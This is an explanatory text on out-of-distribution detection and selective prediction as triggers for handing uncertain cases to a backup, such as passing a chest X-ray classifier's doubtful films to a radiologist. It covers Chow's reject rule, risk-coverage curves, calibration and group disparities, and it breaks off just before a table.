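# Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Prediction as Triggers for Fallback

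## Handing over to a backup when a model may be wrong

Out-of-distribution detection and selective prediction are methods for deciding, one case at a time, whether to use a machine-learning model's answer. Out-of-distribution detection checks whether an input resembles the model's training data. Selective prediction lets the model answer only where it seems likely to be right. An ordinary classifier returns an answer for every input, however strange, and in medicine or driving a wrong answer can injure someone. Designers therefore add a component that withholds some answers and passes those cases to a backup. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces research on the idea back to at least 1970. The EU's AI Act now lists backup plans as one way to make high-risk systems robust.

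This section's running example is a chest X-ray classifier that can pass a film to a radiologist. Chest X-rays make up about 40% of all diagnostic imaging, and radiologists are scarce. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* reports that the UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs and that an estimated 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report. It proposes that software report normal films without a human. Clinics already use software in more limited ways. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* describes a Singapore polyclinic that takes 300 to 450 chest films a month and began using software in January 2025 to sort them into normal and abnormal. Radiologists report the abnormal films the same day and the rest by the following day, and a doctor who doubts a "normal" result can ask for an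 early radiologist's report. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent trial at several centres, in which software processed new patients' films but nobody acted on its output. Many radiologists doubt that software should read these films alone. In an informal poll that accompanied a 2025 conference debate, 68.4% of respondents agreed that current models are not good enough to do so, according to RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*.

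### The trigger and the backup

A trigger is a score that the system computes at run time, together with the threshold at which it hands over. When the score falls on the wrong side of the threshold, the system abstains: it withholds the model's answer, and the fallback (or backup) handles the case. The simplest version, which appears in *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), takes the probabilities π that a classifier assigns to the possible labels of an input x and uses the largest one as the score:

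r(x) = maxᵢ πᵢ(x)

Suppose the X-ray classifier chooses between "normal" and "abnormal" and the hospital sets the threshold at 0.9. A film that the classifier scores 0.96 for "normal" gets an automatic report, while one it scores 0.55 for "abnormal" goes to the radiologist. A higher threshold sends more films to the radiologist and lowers the coverage, the share of films for which the hospital uses the model's answer.

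The backup can be a safe stop, such as a driverless car pulling over, or a simpler controller whose behaviour engineers can predict. It can also be a person or another model, perhaps a larger and slower one. In the X-ray department, a safe stop would mean returning the film unread. The equivalent of a simpler controller would be the ordinary queue, where radiologists read films in the order they arrive.

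A trigger's position relative to the model limits what it can detect. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a "separated" rejector, which filters inputs before they reach the model. Designers typically use it only to catch unusual inputs, because it has no access to the model's output. A "dependent" rejector also uses that output, so it can catch an input that looks ordinary but for which the model gives two labels similar scores.

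### Unfamiliar, unsure and wrong

A score might indicate whether a film is unlike the training data, whether the model is unsure (meaning only that it gives no single label a high probability), or whether the model's answer is wrong. People often treat these as one question, and on many films all three have the same answer.

A model can be confident about an input unlike anything it was trained on. Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2022), in *A knee cannot have lung disease*, trained a copy of CheXnet, a widely used chest X-ray classifier, on 78,468 chest films, then tested it on films of hands, arms and other body parts from three public collections. It classified every one of these as lung disease, and they describe its predictions as overconfident. A trigger based only on confidence can therefore miss a knee film, while one based on how closely the image resembles the training data has a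 good chance of catching it. Such films can reach a chest classifier in practice because staff link images to patient records partly by hand and can mix up the labels when a patient has had several body parts X-rayed. If the software then moves the knee film to the front of the queue, someone with a collapsed lung waits longer.

A chest film with unusually low contrast may be unfamiliar to the model, but the model may still read it correctly. The model may also miss a small tumour on a familiar kind of film and confidently report the film as "normal", leaving the cancer undiagnosed.

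The safety risk comes from a model's wrong answers, and Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) define the monitoring task accordingly in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They call the set of inputs on which a model is correct its scope, and argue that a runtime monitor (their term for the component that rejects unsafe predictions) should catch any input outside it. The scope is specific to one model, so retraining the classifier will probably change which films it gets wrong, even if the training films stay the same.

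Nobody knows at run time whether the model's answer is wrong, since a hospital that already had the correct label would not need the model. Unfamiliar inputs and model uncertainty serve as proxies for error, but they are also hard to measure. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that one common family of detectors measures whether the model's internal features of an input lie far from those of the training data, and another measures whether the model is unsure which label to assign. Neither tests directly whether the input comes from a different distribution. Some designers use both kinds of evidence. The triage system that Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe in *AT-CXR* estimates confidence and fit to the training distribution for each chest X-ray before it decides or abstains.

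### Kinds of shift

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. Two kinds of change can make inputs OOD. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but the relation between input and correct label stays the same, as when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine. In a semantic shift, the correct label for some inputs is not among the model's training labels, as when a chest X-ray shows a disease the labels don't include. The model cannot classify these inputs correctly, however well it was trained.

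Researchers also grade shifts by distance. Near shifts produce inputs that closely resemble the training data, and far shifts produce inputs that plainly do not. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, sorted the inputs a medical system should reject into three types. For a model that reads frontal chest X-rays, the first type is an unrelated image, such as a wrist X-ray. The second is a badly prepared image, such as a chest X-ray that is blurred or taken from the side. The third is a correctly prepared chest X-ray of a condition missing from the training data. The wrist X-ray is a far shift, while the new condition is a near one. The near shift is more worrying for a radiologist because nothing about the image looks out of place.

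These boundaries are less firm than the terms suggest. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) builds a test around a model that separates Alzheimer's patients from healthy people on one type of MRI brain scan. Scans from a different MRI machine count as covariate shift, brains with stroke damage as near-OOD, and hearts as far-OOD. CT scans of the same patients are harder to classify. The correct labels have not changed, so under the strict definition this is only a covariate shift, but CT shows brain shrinkage less clearly and the model has never processed such images. Gutbrod and colleagues moved them to near-OOD because they expected unreliable answers. That is sensible, but it makes the category depend on the model's likely errors, when the definition was supposed to concern only the data. Guérin's group had a similar difficulty with ordinary photographs. They brightened test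 images until a classifier's accuracy had dropped by about 13%. It still labelled more than 80% of them correctly, and no definition settled whether those images were OOD.

### False alarms, misses and the AUROC

A trigger can raise a false alarm, which hands over a case that the model would have got right, or miss an error, which lets a wrong answer through. Guérin and colleagues, using terms from dependable engineering, say that false alarms reduce availability, since the system delivers fewer useful answers, and misses reduce safety. "False alarm" and "miss" mean something different for a novelty detector, which scores only how unlike the training data an input is. Its false alarm is a familiar input that it flags, and its miss is an unfamiliar one that it passes. If it flags the low-contrast film that the classifier reads correctly, the film counts as a correct detection for the novelty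 detector but a false alarm for the trigger.

Most studies summarise a score by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positive cases correctly flagged against the share of negative cases wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* that the AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. It is computed as an average over all pairs of one positive and one negative case, where a pair counts as 1 if the order is correct, ½ if the scores tie and 0 if the order is wrong.

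Take five films with made-up novelty scores, where a film that does not show a chest counts as positive.

| Film | Novelty score |
|---|---|
| Knee | 0.9 |
| Chest A | 0.7 |
| Hand | 0.6 |
| Chest B | 0.6 |
| Chest C | 0.2 |

There are six pairs. The knee ranks above all three chest films, which gives 3 points. The hand ranks below chest A, ties with chest B and ranks above chest C, which gives 1.5. The AUROC is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the X-ray study by Wollek and colleagues, a score built from the model's largest raw output had AUROCs between 0.675 and 0.786 for telling other body parts from chests. A score built from distances between internal features had AUROCs between 0.973 and 0.988 on the same films.

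An AUROC can't be used to choose a threshold, because it is the same at every threshold. Here it is 0.75 whether the system flags scores of 0.8 and above or 0.6 and above. At 0.8, the system catches the knee, misses the hand and raises no false alarm. At 0.6, it catches both but also sends two good chest films to the radiologist.

AUROC also ignores how rare the positive cases are. If one film in 1,000 is not a chest, and a detector flags every such film along with 5% of the chest films, the radiologist will receive about 50 false alarms for each correct one, even though the detector is excellent by most published standards. Interpreting an AUROC also requires knowing which cases counted as positive. In OOD benchmarks these are usually the unfamiliar inputs, while in a study of a model's mistakes they would be the wrong answers. An AUROC of 0.95 for detecting unfamiliar inputs does not imply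 a similar score for detecting wrong answers.

### The argument for relying on a trigger

The case for letting such a trigger guard a system rests on five premises.

1. The model's errors leave a mark in some score that is available at run time.
2. A threshold on that score can keep the error rate of the accepted answers below a target.
3. The threshold still works when conditions change.
4. Nobody is steering the score.
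5. The backup does better than the model on the cases it receives, in time and at the volume that arrives.

The conclusion is that the system as a whole errs less than the model would alone, and that the answers it does give automatically meet the target. A little arithmetic shows how the parts fit. If c is the coverage, the overall error rate is

c × (error rate on accepted films) + (1 − c) × (the backup's error rate on the rest).

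Suppose the classifier reads 80% of films with a 2% error rate, and would get 15% of the remaining films wrong. Without a trigger, it reads every film and its overall error rate is 4.6%. If a trigger hands the remaining films to a radiologist who misreads 5% of them, the overall error rate falls to 2.6%.

If the score were unrelated to the model's errors, the trigger would send the radiologist a random sample of films. The accepted films would contain the same proportion of mistakes as the full set.

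The second premise is stronger than the first because a mark alone does not guarantee a usable threshold. Errors may be more common at low confidence while some, like the knees, are still among the most confident answers. If 2% of even the most confident answers are wrong and the target is 1%, the hospital can raise the threshold until it has handed over every film and still not reach the target.

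The hospital also has to choose any threshold using past films whose diagnoses it already knows. It then applies that threshold to next year's patients, who may be imaged on a new machine or during an outbreak of a previously rare disease. If the model was wrong on 1% of the old films that scored 0.9, it might be wrong on 4% of the new ones with that score. So the argument holds only if the threshold still works after such changes, or if someone at least notices in time when it doesn't.

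A threshold that works well under ordinary changes, such as new machines and new diseases, can fail against an attacker, who searches for exactly the errors that the score does not reveal. For example, someone making a false insurance claim could alter an image until the classifier gives the wrong diagnosis with high confidence. Someone else could submit images that repeatedly set off the trigger, to overload the radiologists.

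The premise about the backup is the easiest to forget because it isn't about the model or the score. If the radiologist in the example above is tired and misreads 20% of the hardest fifth of the films, the overall error rate becomes 5.6%. That is worse than having no trigger, even though the accepted answers are as reliable as before. Some designs compare the model's accuracy with the backup's. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, describe CoDoC, which learns from past cases how accurate the model and the clinicians are at each level of the model's confidence, from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease). It accepts the model's answer near the two ends and sends cases with middling scores to a clinician, because clinicians did better on those. On historic UK mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual workflow and missed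 no true positives, but nobody had yet tried it in a working clinic.

The trigger did not affect the workload of the clinicians who made those historic readings. In a live system, the trigger determines how many X-rays clinicians receive. In a country where hundreds of thousands of X-rays have already waited a month, a correct reading may come too late to help. Cases can also arrive all at once, as happened when a blackout in San Francisco caused a surge of requests from Waymo's driverless cars to its remote staff.

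## The reject option and the trade-off between coverage and risk

A hospital that installs a trigger has to choose the confidence threshold above which the model answers. If the hospital knows what a referral costs, it can set the threshold using a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970. Chow had worked on the reject option since at least 1957, when he applied it to character recognition.

### Chow's rule

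Suppose that a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and that handing any film to the radiologist has a loss of ε. Let r(x) be the probability that the model's answer on film x is wrong. The expected loss is then r(x) for answering and ε for rejecting, so answering is better when r(x) < ε and rejecting is better when r(x) > ε. Because the choice on one film doesn't affect the others, this rule also minimizes the total expected loss.

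If p(y|x) is the true probability of label y, the best answer is the most probable label, and

r(x) = 1 − max p(y|x)

The model should answer when its largest probability exceeds 1 − ε, where ε is the cost of a referral divided by the cost of an error. If a wrong report costs as much as 20 readings by a radiologist, ε is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.95. With two labels, the more probable one has at least a 50% chance of being correct, so if a referral costs more than half as much as an error, the model should never reject a case.

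*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) also gives the rule for when some errors are worse than others. The model picks the label with the lowest expected loss, and r(x) becomes that loss. Suppose a missed abnormality has a loss of 20, a false "abnormal" has a loss of 1 and a referral has a loss of 0.5. If a film has a 4% chance of being abnormal, the expected loss is 0.8 for reporting it as normal and 0.96 for reporting it as abnormal. Both are higher than 0.5, so the film should go to the radiologist, even though the model is 96% sure that it is normal.

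All of this assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate. If the model is right on only 80% of the films it scores at 0.96, the rule will accept films it should refer.

### Coverage and selective risk

Often nobody can name the cost of a rejection. Franc and colleagues mention cases where errors and rejections come in different units, such as harm to patients and hours of staff time. The hospital can then set a limit on coverage or on selective risk. Let c(x) be 1 if the system accepts the model's answer on x and 0 if it rejects it, and let ℓ be the loss from the answer (1 if wrong and 0 if right, in the simplest case). Then

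coverage: φ = E[c(x)]

selective risk: R = E[ℓ · c(x)] / φ

Here E is the average over all cases the system will receive. Dividing by φ makes R the average loss on accepted cases only. The hospital can state its goal in three ways.

| Formulation | The hospital fixes | The system seeks | Resulting threshold on r(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-based | The cost of a rejection | The lowest expected cost | The cost of a rejection |
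| Bounded-improvement | The highest acceptable selective risk | The highest coverage | The highest value that keeps the average within the limit |
| Bounded-coverage | The lowest acceptable coverage | The lowest selective risk | The value that lets through the required share of cases |

Franc and colleagues proved that all three lead to the same strategy, which is to choose the label with the lowest expected loss, then accept the answer if r(x) is below a threshold. If r(x) exactly equals the threshold in many cases, the system may have to accept some of them at random to meet its limit.

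A limit on selective risk applies to the average, so it doesn't protect each patient equally. If 900 films each have a 0.5% chance of error and another 100 each have a 5% chance, the average is 0.95%. A system with a 1% target can therefore accept them all, including the 100 films whose risk is five times the target.

The proof also shows that if the hospital sets a target coverage or selective risk, any score that ranks cases in the same order as r(x) is sufficient, because the hospital can find the cut-off from past cases. Only Chow's version requires the score to be a correct probability.

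### Drawing and reading a risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve plots a model's error rate on the cases it accepts against the share of cases it accepts. To draw one, an evaluator sorts test cases with known answers from most to least confident, then accepts them one at a time, recording the error rate among all accepted cases after each addition. With a useful confidence score, the curve starts low and climbs to the model's ordinary error rate at full coverage.

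*SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) reports such figures for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The paper's plain network used its largest probability as the score, a method called softmax response. The last column below, derived from these figures by subtraction, gives the plain network's approximate error rate on the 5% of images that each step newly rejects.

| Coverage | Selective risk, plain network | Selective risk, SelectiveNet | Plain network's error rate on newly rejected images |
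|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | 6.79% | – |
| 95% | 4.55% | 4.16% | 49% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% | 34% |
| 85% | 1.78% | 1.43% | 22% |
| 80% | 1.05% | 0.86% | 13% |
| 75% | 0.63% | 0.48% | 7% |
| 70% | 0.42% | 0.32% | 4% |

In the first step, the network was wrong on about half of the images it rejected, so it lost only about one correct answer for each error it avoided. By the last step, it was losing about 27 correct answers for each error avoided.

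### Adding the backup's errors

The curve leaves out the backup's errors, which count towards the system's total, as in the earlier X-ray example. Suppose a model makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases. Rejecting the 2,000 least confident cases leaves 120 errors among the 8,000 it accepts, so the selective risk falls from 5% to 1.5%. The other 380 errors are among the rejected cases, where the model's error rate is 380 / 2,000 = 19%.

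| Who handles the 2,000 rejected cases | Errors on accepted cases | Errors on rejected cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model (no rejection) | 120 | 380 | 500 |
| A backup with 8% error | 120 | 160 | 280 |
| A backup with 20% error | 120 | 400 | 520 |

The first backup removes 220 errors and the second adds 20. A backup reduces errors only if it errs on fewer than 19% of the rejected cases, which is the model's error rate on them. Comparing the backup with the model's overall error rate of 5% is misleading, because a backup that errs on 15% of the rejected cases looks three times worse than the model but still removes 80 errors. The backup's error rate must also be measured on the rejected cases, since these may be harder for people too.

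The same reasoning shows when to stop raising the threshold. Suppose the plain CIFAR-10 network has a backup that errs on 8% of the images it receives. At 80% coverage, the selective risk is 1.05% and the total error rate is about 2.4%. At 70% coverage, the selective risk falls to 0.42%, but the total error rate rises to about 2.7% because the backup is now redoing images that the network mostly had right. Selective risk alone would therefore make the higher threshold look like an improvement. In Chow's terms, the cost of rejecting a case is the backup's chance of getting it wrong, so the system should hand over a case only when the model's chance of error is higher.

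### Networks that learn to abstain

Softmax response adds a threshold to a finished network. Around 2019 researchers began to build rejection into a network's training instead. SelectiveNet has a shared body with three outputs, or heads. One predicts the label and one produces the accept-or-reject score. The third predicts the label on every training image, so that the network doesn't neglect the images it plans to reject. For a target coverage c, the first two heads train on the loss

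selective risk + λ · max(0, c − φ)²

The second term penalises the network when its coverage φ falls below the target, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. At 80% coverage, SelectiveNet's error rate was 0.86%, compared with 1.05% for the plain network.

Both networks missed their coverage targets at first. When Geifman and El-Yaniv set the target at 75%, SelectiveNet made predictions for 80% of the test images. The plain network, with a threshold chosen on its training images, made predictions for only 64%. The researchers corrected this by choosing the threshold on separate images, which need no labels because coverage doesn't depend on whether the predictions are correct.

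Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, treat abstention as one more label. The network acts like a gambler who splits a stake between several horses and a reserve. A bet on the right label pays o times the amount, and the reserve comes back unchanged. Training maximises the average of

log(o · p(correct label) + p(abstain))

A higher payoff o favors betting over holding back. The payoff has to lie between 1 and the number of labels, because the best strategy is never to bet if it is below 1 and to bet everything if it is above the number of labels. Unlike with SelectiveNet, one trained network serves every coverage level.

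The gains over softmax response were modest. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) introduces a later method that mixes the network's own predictions into its training labels. It reports CIFAR-10 error rates at 90% coverage of 1.93% for this method, 2.19% for Deep Gamblers, 2.43% for SelectiveNet and 2.89% for softmax response. The Self-Adaptive Training and Deep Gamblers networks were also slightly more accurate at full coverage, so part of their lead came from better classification.

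The newer methods did less well in broader tests. In *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) compared 18 methods on 44 image and tabular datasets. They found no clear winner, and most methods did not differ significantly. Some of the tested variants keep the special training but replace the learned rejection score with the largest class probability.

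Researchers still propose new training losses, such as the one in *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026). Another approach trains a separate model to predict the first model's errors. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2026) applies this to forecasts. Its predicted ranking of errors correlated with the true ranking at 0.71 to 0.90 on data from the same source. The correlation was lower on new collections until the error-predicting model was retrained on some of the new data.

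### Comparing whole curves

Researchers who want to compare methods without picking a coverage level usually report the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the selective risk averaged over all coverage levels. Lower is better. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this average is misleading because it gives far too much weight to errors in the most confident predictions.

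For example, suppose a model reads five films and gets two wrong. Score A ranks them, from most to least confident, as wrong, right, right, right, wrong. Score B ranks them as right, wrong, right, wrong, right. Both put three of the six right-wrong pairs in the correct order, so both have an AUROC of 0.5 for telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Films accepted | Selective risk, A | Selective risk, B | Generalised risk, A | Generalised risk, B |
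|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1 | 0/1 | 1/5 | 0/5 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| 5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |

Averaging the selective risks gives an AURC of about 0.50 for A and 0.35 for B. Nearly all the difference comes from the top row, where A accepts one film and gets it wrong, so its selective risk is 100%.

The generalised risk, which Traub and colleagues propose, divides the accepted errors by all the films instead of only the accepted ones. It is the chance that an incoming film ends up with a wrong answer that nobody catches. The area under its curve is the AUGRC, and for a model with accuracy a it equals

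(1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

This is 0.20 for both scores. The formula also shows that the AUGRC improves whenever accuracy or ranking improves while the other stays fixed.

This steady improvement is one of five requirements that Traub and colleagues set for a summary measure. The measure should also reflect both the classifier and the ranking, be easy to interpret as a ranking measure, and work with any confidence score and any kind of error. None of the existing measures they examined met all five. AUROC, for instance, does not reflect how many errors the classifier makes.

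Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 confidence scores on five of six datasets. On CIFAR-10, AURC rated a score based on Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off, above a Deep Gamblers network that had both better accuracy and better confidence ranking. A few confident failures on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images caused this result.

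The AUGRC is better suited to developing methods than to running a hospital. It averages over thresholds that a hospital would never use, and a confident error on a real patient deserves a close look even if it distorts an average. Traub and colleagues still treat selective risk as the figure to report once the threshold is fixed.

AURC is easier to interpret on a scale with fixed reference points. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) rescales it so that 0 means perfect rejection and 1 means random rejection. The paper's model identifies molecules from mass spectra, and its first choice was correct only 13% of the time. The best rejection score had a rescaled AURC of about 0.35. Two scores that measured distance from the training data had values of about 0.98, so for this task rejecting unfamiliar spectra was hardly better than rejecting at random.

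### Why real curves fall short of the ideal

If the score were perfect, a model would reject every wrong answer before any right one. A model with accuracy a would then make no errors at any coverage up to a, and above that its selective accuracy would be a / coverage. The model with 500 errors in 10,000 cases could in principle answer 95% of them without a mistake. Its actual error rate at 80% coverage was 1.5%, compared with an ideal of zero.

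Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, put an upper bound on this gap by adding up five sources of error:

- Some inputs are ambiguous, so even the best possible classifier would get them wrong at times.
- The model may be too simple for the task.
- The score may rank cases in the wrong order.
- A finite test set adds random variation.
- Imperfect training and changes in the data add a remainder.

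The experiments varied these one at a time. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 categories, larger networks came closer to the ideal than a small one. The gap was wider on images whose labels human annotators disagreed about, and no trigger can remove the part of the gap that comes from this ambiguity.

The calibration result matters most when choosing a score. Temperature scaling, a common repair for overconfidence, scales all of a model's raw outputs by the same factor. It brought the model's confidences closer to the true frequencies but left the gap almost unchanged, because it barely changes the order of the cases. If the order stays the same, the model accepts the same cases at 80% coverage as before. Averaging five separately trained networks, which does reorder cases, reduced the gap most.

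Rabanser and Papernot found that the gap also grew when the data changed, both with artificially corrupted photographs and with cancer images from a different hospital. A hospital may therefore get a worse curve in use than the one it drew before installation.

### When a higher threshold makes things worse

Raising the threshold lowers coverage, but it doesn't always improve the accepted answers. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, gives the exact condition. Moving the threshold from t₁ up to t₂ drops the cases with confidence between the two. If w is the share of the originally accepted cases that remain, then

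accuracy at t₁ = w · accuracy at t₂ + (1 − w) · accuracy on the dropped cases

Raising the confidence threshold lowers accuracy whenever the predictions it drops were more accurate than the ones it keeps. Doku calls such a range of confidence an inversion zone, and a higher threshold never lowers accuracy if and only if there are no such zones. Designers can easily check for them by sorting past cases into bands of confidence and looking for a band that is more accurate than those above it.

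Doku found a case where rejecting more predictions increased the error. A system that predicts movie ratings was trained on early ratings and tested on later ones, using the number of past ratings as its confidence score. Rejecting the least confident 10% of predictions cut the typical error from 1.027 to 1.021 rating points, but rejecting 25% raised it to 1.035. When a user has a long history, the system has plenty of data about them, but their tastes may have changed. For new users, where missing data was the main problem, rejecting predictions with the same kind of score cut the error from 1.057 to 1.012.

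A trigger can pass the check for inversion zones and still not be useful. On 10,000 hospital admissions, a model that assigned patients to care pathways was right 34.8% of the time. Doku found no inversion zones in five bands of confidence, and accuracy rose with the threshold, but reaching 93% accuracy meant answering only 3% of the cases.

### Groups that abstention leaves behind

An inversion zone can affect one group of patients even when the average shows no sign of it. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested for this on five datasets in which a model can learn a misleading shortcut. One contained 156,848 chest X-rays for detecting pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat effusion with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then tends to miss patients with fluid but no tube,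 who are the most likely to be undiagnosed.

For each dataset, they formed groups from every combination of the correct label and the shortcut feature, such as effusion without a tube. They then trained ordinary models and tracked accuracy in each group as they raised the confidence threshold.

| Dataset | Examples | Task | Shortcut | Worst group's accuracy as coverage fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
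| CelebA | 202,599 photos | Hair colour | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds | 11,788 photos | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | 156,848 X-rays | Pleural effusion | Chest tube or other device | Mixed |
| CivilComments | 448,000 comments | Toxicity | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | 412,349 sentence pairs | Whether one sentence follows from the other | Negation words | Rose slowly |

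Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, cutting coverage to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the second-worst group's from 77% to 95%. Every group improved, but the gap between these two grew from 12 points to 20.

To test whether the trigger itself was at fault, Jones and colleagues compared it with a hypothetical trigger that accepted the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread them across the groups at random. The worst group did substantially better under the hypothetical trigger.

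Jones and colleagues explain the effect of a confidence threshold using each case's margin, which is the model's confidence if its prediction is right and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong. The threshold removes the cases with margins closest to zero. In a group where the model is usually right, most margins far from zero are positive, so the remaining cases are more accurate. In a group where it is wrong more than half the time, most of those margins are negative, and raising the threshold leaves mainly confident mistakes. Jones and colleagues proved this for a broad family of symmetric margin distributions that includes the normal distribution. The result matches CelebA, where the worst group's accuracy was below 50% before any cases were removed.

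As a remedy, they kept the same trigger but trained new models to minimise the loss on whichever group was doing worst. This brought the groups' accuracies closer together before any abstention. Raising the threshold then helped the worst group too, though small gaps remained on the X-rays and the bird photographs. The method requires group labels in the training data, so it can't be used for a shortcut that nobody has noticed.

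## Confidence scores and why networks are overconfident on unfamiliar inputs

A confidence threshold lets through a model's confident mistakes. Some of these mistakes come from the way a neural network computes its confidence, and they often become more common when inputs differ from the training data.

### From raw outputs to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each label, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

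pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The largest of these probabilities is the softmax confidence. If the X-ray classifier gives "normal" a logit of 4 and "abnormal" a logit of 1, its confidence in "normal" is 95%. Only the difference between the logits matters, so logits of 104 and 101 would give the same confidence. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the classifier can't give both labels a low probability, even for a knee film.

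### Calibration and temperature scaling

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is correct on 90% of the films it scores at 0.9. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts test cases into bins by confidence, often 15 of them, and computes

ECE = Σ (share of cases in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

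Suppose a model assigns a confidence of about 0.95 to 60 films and gets 54 of them right (90%), then assigns about 0.70 to another 40 and gets 30 right (75%). It is overconfident on the first group and underconfident on the second. Both gaps add to the ECE, which is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05.

In 2017, Guo and colleagues showed that the neural networks of the time were often overconfident, and that temperature scaling could correct this on familiar data. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T before applying softmax. An engineer chooses the T that makes the correct labels of some past cases as probable as possible. With T = 2, the 95% in the example above becomes 82%, and the predicted label stays the same. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports that temperature scaling cut the ECE of ConvNeXt, a recent image classifier, from 0.094 to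 0.016 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

### Calibration is not ranking

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still produce confidence scores that are useless for triggering fallback. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) point out in *Calibrated Selective Classification* that a model which always outputs the average rate is calibrated. If 10% of films are abnormal, a model that scores every film 0.9 for "normal" is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is zero. But it misses every abnormality, and because every film has the same score, no threshold can separate its errors from its correct answers.

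Conversely, a poorly calibrated model can still separate its correct predictions from its errors. Suppose a model is right on 80% of films, and always scores 0.99 when it is right and 0.98 when it is wrong. Its ECE is about 0.19, which is very poor, yet rejecting predictions scored below 0.985 removes every error.

Rabanser and Papernot measure ranking error separately from calibration. At a given coverage, ranking error is the average chance of being right on the best possible selection of cases, minus the same average on the cases the system accepts. Temperature scaling barely changes the order of the cases, and with two labels it doesn't change it at all. Earlier studies disagreed about whether recalibration helps or harms abstention.

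Miscalibration can still damage a ranking if it affects some kinds of cases more than others. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) examines a model that predicts 25 clinical conditions. For many of them, rejecting the least confident cases did not steadily improve the results. The problem tended to be worse for conditions where the model was badly calibrated on patients who had the condition, and using a single temperature for all patients would not fix it.

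Calibration also matters to anyone who reads the confidence score. In an example from Fisch and colleagues, a patient has a 30% risk of lung cancer. The prediction "no cancer" is probably right, but a doctor who knows the risk is 30% may choose a different care plan.

### Why confidence grows far from the data

Many image classifiers are ReLU networks, which contain a step that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the confidence of such networks approaches 100% as inputs move away from the training data in almost any direction.

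The proof starts with an input x and multiplies it by a growing factor α.

1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input.
2. These regions are convex, so a straight path that leaves one can never re-enter it. Since there are only finitely many, the path eventually stays in one region for good.
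3. In that region, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. The label whose logit has the highest rate pulls ahead, and its lead grows without limit.
4. As the lead grows, the softmax confidence approaches 1.

The only condition is that no two labels have identical slopes within a region, which an ordinary trained network is very unlikely to violate.

For example, suppose a network takes a single number x as input, outputs the logits 2x and x, and was trained on inputs between −1 and 1. Its confidence for positive x is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). This is 73% at x = 1, the edge of the training data, and about 99.995% at x = 10, whatever the input represents. The network is therefore far more confident at x = 10 than on any of its training data. Temperature scaling with T = 2 only moves the point where confidence reaches 99.995% to x = 20.

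Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so it can't by itself explain why a chest classifier is confident about knees. Hein and colleagues tested how much this limit reduces overconfidence by scaling up images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident, then clipping the pixels back to the valid range. On four datasets, ordinary networks remained over 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the clipped images.

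They also tried to remove this overconfidence through training. Their method adds noise images to the training set, searches near each one for the image that makes the network most confident, and penalises that confidence. The table gives the average confidence of two networks trained on CIFAR-10, and the AUROC for separating each set of unfamiliar images from CIFAR-10 images. CIFAR-10 has ten labels, so the lowest possible confidence is 0.10.

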